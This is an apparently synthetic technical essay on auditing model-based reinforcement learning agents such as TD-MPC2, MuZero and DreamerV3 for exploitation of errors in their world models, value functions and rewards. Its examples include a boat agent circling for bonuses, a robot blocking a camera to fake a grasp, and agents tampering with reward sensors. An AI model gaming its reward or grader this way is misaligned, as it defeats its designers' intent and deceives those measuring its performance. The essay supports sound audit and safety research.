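# Auditing the world model, value function and planner of a model-based agent for reward exploitation

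## The parts of a model-based agent and how they produce a decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. A model-based agent also has a model of its surroundings, usually learned, so it can estimate what an action would lead to before taking it. These agents play board games and Atari games, collect diamonds in Minecraft and control simulated robots.

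A model-based agent prefers the plan that scores best by its own predictions, and a plan can score best merely because one of the agent's learned parts overrates it. If the agent chooses such a plan and the real outcome suffers, it has exploited an error in that part. An audit for exploitation tries to find these cases, so the auditor has to know which part of the agent produces each number.

### The basic concepts

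The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, such as the positions and velocities of a simulated robot's joints. The agent chooses an action a, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a next state, perhaps partly at random, and returns a reward r, a single number. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

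The agent's aim is a high return. This is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99 per cent of its size and a reward a hundred steps away for 37 per cent. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

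A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The policy matters a good deal in an audit because the same state can have different values under different policies. A chess position can have a high value for a grandmaster and a low value for a beginner, and both values are correct. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards.

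By the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state after it. Temporal-difference learning uses this equation to train a value function. It moves the estimate for one state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The agent can therefore learn before an episode ends, but part of its training target is an estimate, so an error at one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

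Moerland and colleagues define the model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. With a model, the agent can try an action, return to the same starting point and try another, which the real environment does not allow.

### One decision, from observation to action

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent whose parts are easy to separate. The agent is designed for continuous control, meaning tasks in which actions are real numbers such as torques. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it among the strongest model-based agents for such tasks as of the mid-2020s, though robustness and reliability in deployment remain open problems.

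Suppose it controls a simulated walking robot at its default settings. The encoder turns the current observation into a latent state z₀, a list of 512 numbers that summarises the situation. The planner, a search procedure, draws 512 candidate plans, each a sequence of three actions. A policy network supplies 24 of them, and the rest come from a normal distribution around the planner's current best guess. For each plan the world model computes z₁ from z₀ and the first action, then z₂ from z₁ and the second, then z₃ from z₂ and the third. The robot does not move during any of this. The reward predictor attaches a reward to each of the three transitions, and the value function estimates the return from z₃ onward. The planner adds these up:

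G = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(z_H)

G is the plan's score, and H is the horizon, the number of imagined steps (here three). The terms r₀ to r_(H−1) are the predicted rewards, z_H is the latent state at the end of the imagined rollout, and V(z_H) is the estimated return from that state onward. Without the last term, the planner would ignore everything after the third step. TD-MPC2 learns action values, Q, and computes V(z_H) by averaging Q over the actions its policy network might choose at z_H. The notation V(z_H) follows *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

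The planner then shifts its normal distribution towards the 64 best plans and samples new plans from it. It does six such rounds. The robot executes only the first action of the resulting plan. At the next step, the agent observes the new situation and plans again, using the old plan, moved up by one step, as its first guess.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and H = 3. Plan A has predicted rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and ends in a latent state with an estimated value of 60. Plan B has predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and ends in a latent state with an estimated value of 63.

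- Plan A: 1 + 0.99 + 0.980 + 0.970 × 60 = 61.19
- Plan B: 0.2 + 0.495 + 0.882 + 0.970 × 63 = 62.71

The planner chooses B, which gives up 1.39 of discounted reward now to reach a final state with a higher estimated value. But if the true value of that state is also 60, B is worth only 59.80, and the agent has chosen the worse plan because of a five per cent error in the value estimate. An overestimate of 1.44, or 2.4 per cent, would have been enough to make the planner choose B.

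The last term makes up most of the score because its multiplier, γ³, is 0.97. For the agent that earns 1 at every step, the three predicted rewards contribute 2.97 to a score of 100 and the value term contributes the other 97.03. TD-MPC2 sets γ between 0.95 and 0.995 according to the length of the task, so the multiplier at H = 3 is between 0.86 and 0.985. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier does not fall below one half until the horizon reaches 69 steps. Lin and colleagues prove that looking ahead reduces the agent's dependence on accurate values by at least a factor of γ^(H−1), compared with an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value. At H = 3 that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is two per cent.

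The planner compares plans, so if all its candidates end in states of nearly equal value, the three predicted rewards determine which one it chooses. An auditor therefore wants to see how much each term differs between the chosen plan and the other candidates, as well as how large the term is.

### Searching at the moment of acting, or training on imagined rollouts

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which also searches each time it acts, but over discrete moves and with a growing tree. Each simulation starts from the latent state of the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have a high estimated value, a high probability under the policy network and few visits so far. At the edge of the tree, the world model computes one new latent state and its reward, the value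 function estimates that state's value, and the search uses the result to update the nodes along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search visited it. Each path's score has the same form as G, with rewards along the way and a discounted value at the end, but the depth varies from path to path.

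How much this search contributes depends on the game. In Go, more search kept improving play. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and that MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which means simply following the policy network. They suggest that by the end of training the network has absorbed the benefits of search. If so, it may also have absorbed the search's mistakes, and the agent may keep making them after an auditor switches the search off.

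*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. When it acts, DreamerV3 samples an action from a policy network, the actor, without any search. It does something like planning earlier, during training. The agent takes latent states from stored experience, lets the actor choose actions inside the world model over a prediction horizon of 16 steps, and estimates the return of each imagined rollout from the predicted rewards and the value function, called the critic in the Dreamer papers. It then adjusts the actor to make actions with better imagined returns more probable. Dreamer's γ is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away keeps about 95 per cent of its weight, and the critic supplies most of the estimated return beyond the horizon.

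With TD-MPC2 or MuZero, an auditor can record the candidates considered for a single action, along with their scores, and compare the chosen one with the rest. Dreamer produces no such list. If an imagined future was overrated during training, its effect is stored in the actor's weights, and the auditor has to generate new imagined rollouts or examine earlier saved copies of the agent to find out where the resulting preference came from.

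The agents also differ in whose return the value function estimates. Dreamer's critic estimates the return of the actor, which also chooses the agent's actions. MuZero's value targets combine real rewards from moves chosen by the search with the search's estimate of the remaining return, so they reflect the return of the agent acting with search. TD-MPC2's value function estimates the return of the policy network, called the nominal policy, but the planner chooses the robot's actions. Comparing V with the returns the robot earns would therefore confuse errors in the value function with the difference between the nominal policy and the planner.

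### What each world model learns to predict

The term "world model" suggests a simulator that produces pictures of the future. Of these agents only Dreamer has one that does.

| Agent | Training targets of the learned model | What an auditor can compare with reality |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Next latent state, reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself | Latent states, rewards and reconstructed images |
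| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state, reward, value | Latent states, rewards and values, but no images |
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Rewards, values and move probabilities |

Dreamer's decoder has to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a version of Dreamer without this step, notes that the requirement forces all information about the observation through the model's hidden state. The decoder also lets a human see what the model predicts. Hafner and colleagues, for example, show 45 frames of video predicted from five real frames and a list of actions. But the actor and critic take latent states as input, not the decoded images, so a convincing video does not prove that the critic's value estimate is correct.

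TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Training penalises the distance between the latent state that the world model predicts and the one that the encoder computes from the real next observation. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations accurately over long stretches is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control. Without a decoder, the model's predictions can't be viewed as images, but each predicted latent state can still be compared with one computed from a real observation.

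MuZero's training lacks even that. It unrolls the model for five steps along a stored sequence of real actions and penalises errors in reward, value and policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition from one latent state to the next has no target of its own. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero with latent states of only four numbers on MountainCar, a small task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. They then traced one successful run through the latent space twice, first by encoding every real observation, then by encoding only the first and letting the world model compute the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but they lay in quite different regions of the latent space, and the same thing happened in repeated experiments. Yet the encoder's latent space had recovered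 much of the real grid of positions and velocities, although it was not trained to do so. The latent states of such an agent can therefore carry readable structure, but an auditor cannot assume in advance that they will.

### Value equivalence

MuZero's training rests on the idea that a model needs to be right only about what planning uses. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made it precise with the Bellman operator. For a policy π, this operator takes any function v that assigns a number to each state, and returns a new one:

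(T_π v)(s) = expected value of [ r + γ v(next state) ], with actions from π

Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and every function in those sets.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct update is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. A model that predicts a single certain next state worth 10 also gives 9.9, even if no such state exists in the environment. The model is then perfect for planning with this value function, although it describes the environment incorrectly. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that deterministic models can suffice for one-step predictions of this kind in random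 environments, which supports the common practice of using them.

Adding policies and functions to the sets shrinks the class of equivalent models, and in the limit only the true model remains. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al., 2021) relaxes the condition by requiring only that the model give the right value for each policy. Many models can meet this condition even if the set contains every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. Such a model's predictions may be arbitrary for anything that does not affect value, such as the background of an image.

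This result requires exact equality and a sufficiently large set of policies. The same paper shows that if one deterministic policy is left out of the set, the model may misjudge that policy, and planning can miss it even if it was the only optimal one. A trained agent has seen data from a narrow range of policies, mostly its own earlier ones. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model gets worse on policies unlike those that gathered the data.

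The training loss also has a problem. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's deviation from proper value equivalence. Voelcker and colleagues show that the loss can still favour wrong estimates if the world model is stochastic, meaning it draws its next state at random. In the coin example, even a perfect stochastic model will often draw the state worth 0 when the real coin led to the state worth 20. The loss compares the two and pulls both estimates towards 10. Deterministic models, such as those in MuZero and TD-MPC2, avoid this particular bias.

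With a value-equivalent model, an auditor cannot rely on the most natural test, which is to compare predicted states with real ones. A predicted state that resembles nothing real may be harmless, and a model that gives correct values for familiar plans may be badly wrong about an unfamiliar one without looking any different.

### Why the parts invite inspection, and why that is not enough

Even so, a modular agent gives an auditor more to check than a single network that turns observations into actions. The auditor can compare the predicted reward with the reward received, and the value function's estimate with the average return over many real runs of the policy it is meant to evaluate. The auditor can also inspect the planner's list of candidates. When something goes wrong, these checks can help show which part was in error.

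Lin and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work that bounds how far a planning agent can fall short of the best possible one, with separate terms for the errors of the world model, the planner and the value function. Measuring the error of each part and adding the errors up is not enough to calculate this bound, because it uses the largest error over all states and actions, which cannot be found from a test set. The bound is also extremely loose. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, it multiplies the value error by about 1.3 million, so with rewards of at most 1, a value error of 0.0001 would permit a shortfall of 129, which is more than the largest possible return.

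Average error on ordinary data doesn't show how overrated the chosen plans are, because the planner favors plans with high scores. If 512 equally good plans have scores with independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 3 on average, even though the scores as a whole are unbiased. The figure will differ in practice because similar plans share errors and TD-MPC2 averages over its best candidates. However, the more plans the agent compares, the more chance there is that it chooses one because its score is too high.

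The parts also affect one another's errors. MuZero's policy network steers the search towards certain moves, and He and colleagues found that the world model is more accurate on those moves. Testing the world model on random moves will therefore understate its accuracy in use, and changing the policy network can expose existing errors. In TD-MPC2, the planner collects the training data, so that data contains few situations that only the nominal policy would enter. Lin and colleagues argue that value errors in those situations therefore go uncorrected, and that the planner then amplifies them.

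## Deciding what counts as exploitation and what the audit needs

A planner that picks the highest-scoring of several hundred plans will usually pick one whose score is too high. This error does harm only if one of the rejected plans was better. An auditor therefore has to know how the agent ranks its plans as well as how large its scoring errors are, and the formal definitions of exploitation are about rankings.

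### Exploitation and reward hacking as wrong rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by comparing two transition models. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Let T be the environment's true transition model and T′ the agent's world model, and let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π if states change according to T. The two models are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

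J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

π is better than π′ in reality but worse in the world model, which is a value inversion. The reward function is part of the task and is the same in both, so the rankings can differ only because the world model predicts the wrong states.

The definition adapts one for reward hacking from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), in which the environment stays the same and the reward function changes. R is the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and R′ is the proxy reward that the agent is trained to earn. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π is better than π′ by the true reward but worse by the proxy.

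Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another, its true reward is at least as high. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true reward 2). A proxy that rewards every room can also be hackable. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom (true reward 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (true reward 3). If the kitchen were worth 2, the same proxy would be unhackable.

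If a world model ranks two policies in the wrong order, one can construct a reward function that ranks them in that same order in the real environment. This turns any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking. The reverse does not hold, and even a perfect world model does not protect against a bad reward. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons at each step, and the true reward is higher for the first button while the proxy reward is higher for the second. The two rewards then rank a policy that always presses the first button and one that always presses the second in opposite orders. No error in the world model could reverse either ranking, because the rewards do not depend on where the presses lead.

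Both definitions require only that a suitable pair of policies exists. The agent may never choose π′, and the difference in return may be tiny. An audit should count exploitation only when the agent selects a plan or policy because an error makes its score too high, and the real outcome is worse as a result. An inversion makes this possible but does not show that it happens.

### Why some inversion almost always exists

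Two uninteresting kinds of world model have no inversions: trivial models, which predict the same return for every policy, and models equivalent to the real environment, which rank every pair of policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines whether any other model can avoid inversions.

A large set of policies here is one that contains at least one policy together with all the policies that result from slightly changing its action probabilities. If the real and predicted returns rise fastest in different directions from that policy, the set must contain an inversion, which is a pair of policies that the two returns rank in opposite orders. This is because some small change to the policy raises the real return and lowers the predicted one, and a small step each way along that direction gives two policies that form an inversion.

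An inversion can be avoided only if the two directions coincide throughout the region. But in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The values of such a function in a small region determine it everywhere, so if the directions coincide in one small region, the two models must rank all policies alike. A non-trivial world model therefore either ranks all policies correctly or has an inversion somewhere.

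The theorem applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some small amount of the best, and also to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. An auditor therefore cannot assume in general that the inversions affect only policies that no trained agent would follow. However, the theorem does not establish how large the inversions are, and an inversion between two policies whose returns differ only in the sixth decimal place counts as much as any other.

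Planners such as TD-MPC2's compare a finite list of candidates, so results about finite sets seem more useful. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies has a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but produces no inversion. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a mild condition that their proof needs, and shows that world models have no such general guarantee. Its counterexample is a task with two states, two actions and three policies. The first policy earns 1 at every step in both states, and the second always earns 0. The third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so its return lies between the other two under any transition model.

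Every world model ranks these three policies correctly, so nothing in the example is exploitable. The example refutes the claim that one can always find a model that ranks policies imperfectly but is still safe. The paper leaves open whether any simple condition would make that claim true. An auditor therefore has to check whether a short list of candidates contains inversions.

### The safe horizon

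The paper then relaxes the definition to ignore small inversions. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the world model. Setting ε = 0 gives the original definition.

Whether a world model can avoid such inversions depends on its accuracy and on how far ahead the return reaches. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Let δ be the largest such distance between the predicted and the true next-state distribution, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The safe horizon is

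H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H(ε, δ), the world model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. The effective horizon describes how quickly the discount factor shrinks later rewards, and differs from the number of steps a planner imagines.

If ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 and γ can be at most 1 − 1/11, or about 0.909. With that γ, the largest possible return is 11. A world model that is never off by more than one percentage point can still misrank two policies, but the return gap between them is then at most 1 in reality, in the model, or in both.

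The proof is short. Write h for the effective horizon. An earlier result bounds the error in any policy's predicted return by

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

An inversion larger than ε requires the world model to underrate one policy and overrate the other by more than 2ε in total, so at least one error must exceed ε. If B is at most ε, no such inversion can occur. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is exactly 1.

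The same formula shows how quickly the guarantee weakens at the discount factors that agents use.

| γ | Effective horizon, and largest possible return | Inversion size that the theorem cannot rule out if δ = 0.01 | δ needed to rule out inversions larger than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.012 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.0028 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 | 0.0001 |
| 0.997 (DreamerV3) | 333 | 256 | 0.000009 |

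At γ = 0.99, the theorem allows a model with errors of one percentage point to misrank two policies by half of the largest possible return. The bound is tight, since the paper constructs a two-state environment that reaches it. In most environments, the misranking is smaller than the bound. In a three-state task with γ = 0.9, a computer search found two exploitable world models with largest errors of 0.81 and 0.64. The first had an inversion of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. The second was more accurate but had a larger inversion of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. Another model mixed the true transition probabilities with 30 per cent random noise and still ranked every policy in the tested family correctly. The size of a model's prediction error therefore does not reliably indicate how badly it misranks policies.

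The theorem is of little direct use for the agents in an audit. Like the bound that Lin and colleagues adapted, it needs a largest error, which no test set can establish. Total variation distance also does not reflect how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a deterministic world model such as TD-MPC2's or MuZero's predicts a latent state that differs even slightly from the true one, the distance is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. The value-equivalent model in the coin example also has a distance of 1, although it makes no error in value. Finally, the theorem assumes that the world model produces the whole return, with true rewards, so it does not cover errors in a value function such as TD-MPC2's.

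### What an audit can still ask

Almost every imperfect world model misranks some pair of policies, so an auditor who reports only that such an inversion exists adds little information. It is more useful to measure how large the inversions are, in which situations they occur, and whether the planner reaches them. An auditor can do this by running the competing plans from the same saved state.

To judge size, the auditor needs a reference to compare the agent with. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a base policy, a reference behaviour under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy optimised for the proxy counts as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's examples, the base policy is typical human driving. For an agent like TD-MPC2, a natural reference is the nominal policy acting without the planner. If adding the planner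 raises the predicted return but lowers the real one, the search is making the agent worse. This test is lenient, because a planner can beat the reference and still reject much better plans among its candidates.

Whether the planner reaches an inversion depends on how widely it searches. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound for an agent that plans in a learned model but considers only a restricted set of policies. Its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most the sum of two amounts:

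- the loss from leaving better policies out of the set
- twice the largest error in predicted return among the policies in the set

Widening the set can only reduce the first amount and increase the second. Arumugam and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in random environments with ten states and two actions. They estimated a model from between 5 and 50 short runs, planned in it with various discount factors, and evaluated the resulting policies with γ = 0.99. Intermediate discount factors did best, and the best discount factor rose with more data. An inversion in a distant part of the policy space may therefore be harmless with one planner and harmful with a stronger one. An audit's results apply to the number of candidates, the horizon and the discount factor tested.

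### Overestimation without loss

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to disappoint. Their illustration, which the article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all truly worth 0. The estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three is on average 0.85, so whoever picks it will be disappointed by 0.85. With more options the effect grows slowly:

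| Equally good plans | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The agent loses nothing in any of these cases, because every plan on the list is worth the same. An auditor who compared predicted with real returns would find a large, systematic error, but correcting it would not improve any decision.

The winner is less overrated when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their paper, where they recalculated the expected disappointment. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for candidates that vary in both quality and error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. On average,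 with fresh measurements, the winner's score is too high by (1 − h²)σκ, and its true value is h²σκ above the average candidate's.

Suppose a planner has 100 plans, and their true values and their errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Then σ is 1.41, h² is 0.5 and κ is 2.51. On average, the winner is overrated by 1.77, and its true value is 1.77 above the mean. The best plan's true value is on average 2.51 above the mean, so the agent loses about 0.7 by choosing the winner, which is less than half the prediction error.

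*Valuing Winners* (2026) studies how to choose among treatments after an experiment. It treats overestimation and regret (the loss from picking the wrong option) as separate targets and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about. An agent that subtracted 1.77 from the winning score would predict its return correctly on average but still choose the same plan.

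An agent can also lose return without overestimating any plan. Suppose plan A is really worth 61.19 and plan B 59.80. If the agent scores B correctly but scores A at only 59, it chooses B and loses 1.39. An auditor should record this as an inversion, but not as exploitation, which would require B to win because its own score is too high. To distinguish the two, the auditor needs the real return of the chosen plan and of at least one rejected plan.

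The agent's own world model cannot supply those real returns. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the practice of evaluating a chosen policy with a model estimated from data. In a sample of 55 papers from *Management Science*, 53 relied on this method. Theoretical analysis and a simulation of matching refugees to places show that it can produce estimates of large benefits that do not exist. An audit that scored a planner's choices with the planner's own modules would make the same mistake.

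### Predicted return, real reward and intended outcome

The real reward, which has so far served as the truth, may itself be wrong. In a well-known boat-racing game, which Skalse and colleagues cite, an agent spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. A world model trained on this game could predict the boat's score perfectly, and the boat would still not finish the race. Besides the predicted and real rewards, an auditor therefore needs to measure the outcome the designers wanted, using a source that did not contribute to the reward.

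| Predicted return | Real reward | Intended outcome | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Good | No sign of exploitation in this case |
| High | Low | Bad | An error in a learned module that the planner has exploited, if a better plan was available |
| High | High | Bad | Reward misspecification |
| High | Low | Good | A reward that fails to register success, together with a prediction error |
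| Low | High | Good | Underestimation, which may make the agent pass over good plans elsewhere |

Every test that compares predictions with rewards will miss the case in the third row. Making the world model and value function more accurate does not help, because it lets the agent pursue the wrong reward more effectively. This case also includes tampering with the sensors or memory that produce the reward, if the agent's modules have learned to predict the result.

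A single low return in the second row may be bad luck, since the prediction is an average over possible futures. With TD-MPC2, part of the gap between predicted and actual return may come from the difference between the planner and the nominal policy. The auditor has to repeat the runs and allow for this difference before blaming a module. A value function that has learned a different goal from the reward can produce the same result, and the auditor can only distinguish that case by looking inside the networks.

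Whether a measurement is independent depends on how the reward works. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which the learned reward wrongly scored as success. A second judge watching the same camera would have made the same mistake, but a weight sensor in the gripper would have shown that it was empty. They also mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and performed so far beyond earlier agents that it broke the simulator. If the audit's real returns come from a simulator, a bug in the simulator can raise them, and only a check on whether the movement is physically possible would reveal the error.

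One set of measurements at the end of training may not be enough. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a study of hand-built proxy rewards in nine settings, which found reward hacking in five. An auditor who measures all three quantities on several saved copies of the agent, with both weaker and stronger search, is more likely to see where they diverge.

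### Whether maximising a score means searching for its errors

Random errors in the scores are enough to produce the optimizer's curse when an agent picks the highest-scoring option. Some AI alignment researchers make a stronger argument about graders, their term for any procedure that scores plans. In a model-based agent, the grader is the reward predictor and the value function, applied to imagined rollouts. They argue that no grader is accurate on every possible plan, and that an agent built to find the plan with the highest grade has no reason to avoid plans the grader overrates. If the overrating is large enough, those plans get the highest grades, so they are the ones the agent is built to find. A designer who strengthens the search then also has to protect the grader against it.

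Those who make this argument conclude that designers should not build capable agents this way. A cleaning robot that aims for a high estimate of cleanliness has a different goal from one that aims for clean rooms. The two behave alike until the first becomes good enough at finding plans that raise the estimate but leave the rooms dirty. It can do this without tampering with any equipment, because the mistake can lie entirely in its own predictions.

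It seems that some reflective agents would limit their planner's search, but this does not remove the problem. An agent that could reason about its own methods would foresee that an unlimited search turns up plans that only look good. It would limit the search for the sake of its goal, as someone planning a journey compares a few sensible routes instead of every conceivable plan. It would treat a high score as evidence that a plan is good, not as valuable in itself. But it would still pick the best-looking of the plans it considers, and it would have to use the same fallible grader to judge which planning habits worked in the past.

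Another reply is that agents that maximise may outperform agents that hold back, so developers who give up maximising could lose to those who do not. The evidence from existing agents is mixed. More search kept helping MuZero in Go, but in Atari it helped only up to a point. In experiments by Arumugam and colleagues, agents with poor models did better when they did not plan as far ahead. Maximising harder seems to help when the model is good, but an agent with a poor model can do better by holding back.

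TD-MPC2 and MuZero are explicit maximising planners, so the original argument applies to them directly. The reply about reflection does not apply, because neither agent evaluates how it searches. The planner runs the same procedure at every step, however implausible the scores. The reply about competition is a reason developers might keep building such planners, but it is no reason to trust them. With DreamerV3, the original argument applies to the actor's training.

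The argument doesn't establish how much damage to expect. Both planners concentrate on plans that already look good or that their policy network suggests, which keeps them away from most of the plans they would overrate. A walking robot that plans three steps ahead also has far fewer ways to exploit errors in its value function than an agent making long plans in an open-ended world, the case that most worries the proponents. The argument is a good reason to look for exploited errors in today's planners, but the size of those errors has to be measured.

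### The access each test needs

An auditor should settle what access is available before choosing tests, because some questions have no answer without it. There are four kinds:

- **Logs** contain the observations, actions and rewards of past episodes. They are much more useful if they also contain the planner's candidates with their scores, since these are hard to reconstruct later without the random seeds.
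- **Module queries** let the auditor supply an observation or a latent state with a sequence of actions, and read off the predicted states, rewards and values.
- **A resettable simulator** can save a situation, run one plan, return to exactly the same situation and run another.
- **Weights** are the networks' parameters. With them the auditor can read internal activations, compute how a score responds to small changes in the input, and retrain a module.

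| Test | Minimum access | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| World model against recorded reality | Logs and module queries | A simulator allows actions that the agent never took |
| Value function against real returns | Logs and module queries, if the policy it describes is the one that acted | A simulator allows runs of the nominal policy from chosen states |
| Agreement among the learned parts | Module queries | Logs supply realistic starting points |
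| Whether the planner selects errors | Candidate lists, module queries and a resettable simulator | Weights allow the auditor to replace one module at a time |
| Search for situations that fool the agent | Module queries and a simulator | Weights make the search much faster |
| Tracing an error inside the networks | Weights | Earlier saved copies show when the error appeared |
| Repair and second audit | Weights, training code and data, and whatever the first audit used | New situations that nobody used in the repair |

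The resettable simulator is the hardest to do without. On a physical robot, the auditor can compare the chosen plan's predicted return with what the robot earned, but can't return to the same moment and try the planner's second choice. The best substitute is to set up similar starting situations many times and randomly assign the competing plans to them. This measures the average difference between the plans, but it is noisier and more expensive. With logs alone, an auditor can show that the agent overrates the plans it chooses, but usually can't show that a better plan was available.

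## Testing the world model's predictions

To test a world model, an auditor has it predict the outcome of some actions, takes the same actions in the environment and compares the results. With a simulator that can return to a saved situation, the procedure is:

1. Save the state of the environment, along with any earlier observations the encoder needs.
2. Fix a sequence of actions.
3. Encode the starting situation once, and let the world model compute all later latent states from the actions alone.
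4. Return to the saved state, take the same actions in the environment and encode each new observation.
5. At every step, compare the imagined latent state with the encoded one, and the predicted reward with the real one.

The auditor doesn't correct the model during the third step because a planner doesn't correct it either. If the auditor supplied each real observation before asking for the next prediction, small errors would not build up.

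The auditor should report the error at each horizon separately and focus on the horizons the agent uses. An error that appears only at step 30 can't directly affect TD-MPC2 or DreamerV3, whose default horizons are three and 16 steps. The auditor also needs a baseline. A common one is persistence, the prediction that nothing changes, which is hard to beat over a few steps if the environment changes slowly.

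### Which actions to test

Recorded actions are the easiest to test because the logs already contain the real outcomes, but they usually come from the same kind of behaviour as the training data. Random actions cover a wider range, though many are actions no planner would pick. The planner's proposed actions matter most for exploitation, but most of them were never taken, so the auditor has to execute them in a simulator.

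A world model's low error on recorded actions is weak evidence that it will predict the results of planned actions accurately. Developers often train world models on recordings of expert behaviour, but a planner chooses actions for their score, even if an expert would never take them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect with the "model-simulator gap", which is the real distance to the goal after a plan minus the distance the model predicted, both measured in latent space. A large positive gap means the plan ended much farther from the goal than the model predicted.

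One experiment compared two planners on PointMaze, a navigation task, with 50 unseen trajectories. One planner improved its actions by following the gradient of the predicted distance, and its gap grew as it optimised. The other used the cross-entropy method, which samples many plans and concentrates on the best, and it had almost no gap. TD-MPC2's planner also works by sampling, so it may be less prone to this problem than a gradient-based planner, but a single navigation task is weak evidence for that.

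Average error is also a poor predictor of which plans will fail. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested LeWorldModel (LeWM) on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. LeWM learns from video, without rewards, to predict its own next latent state, and a planner is added afterwards. The test used expert training data, held-out expert data, random actions, and random actions with altered colours, shapes and backgrounds. Prediction error rose as the data became less familiar, but at every level of familiarity the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

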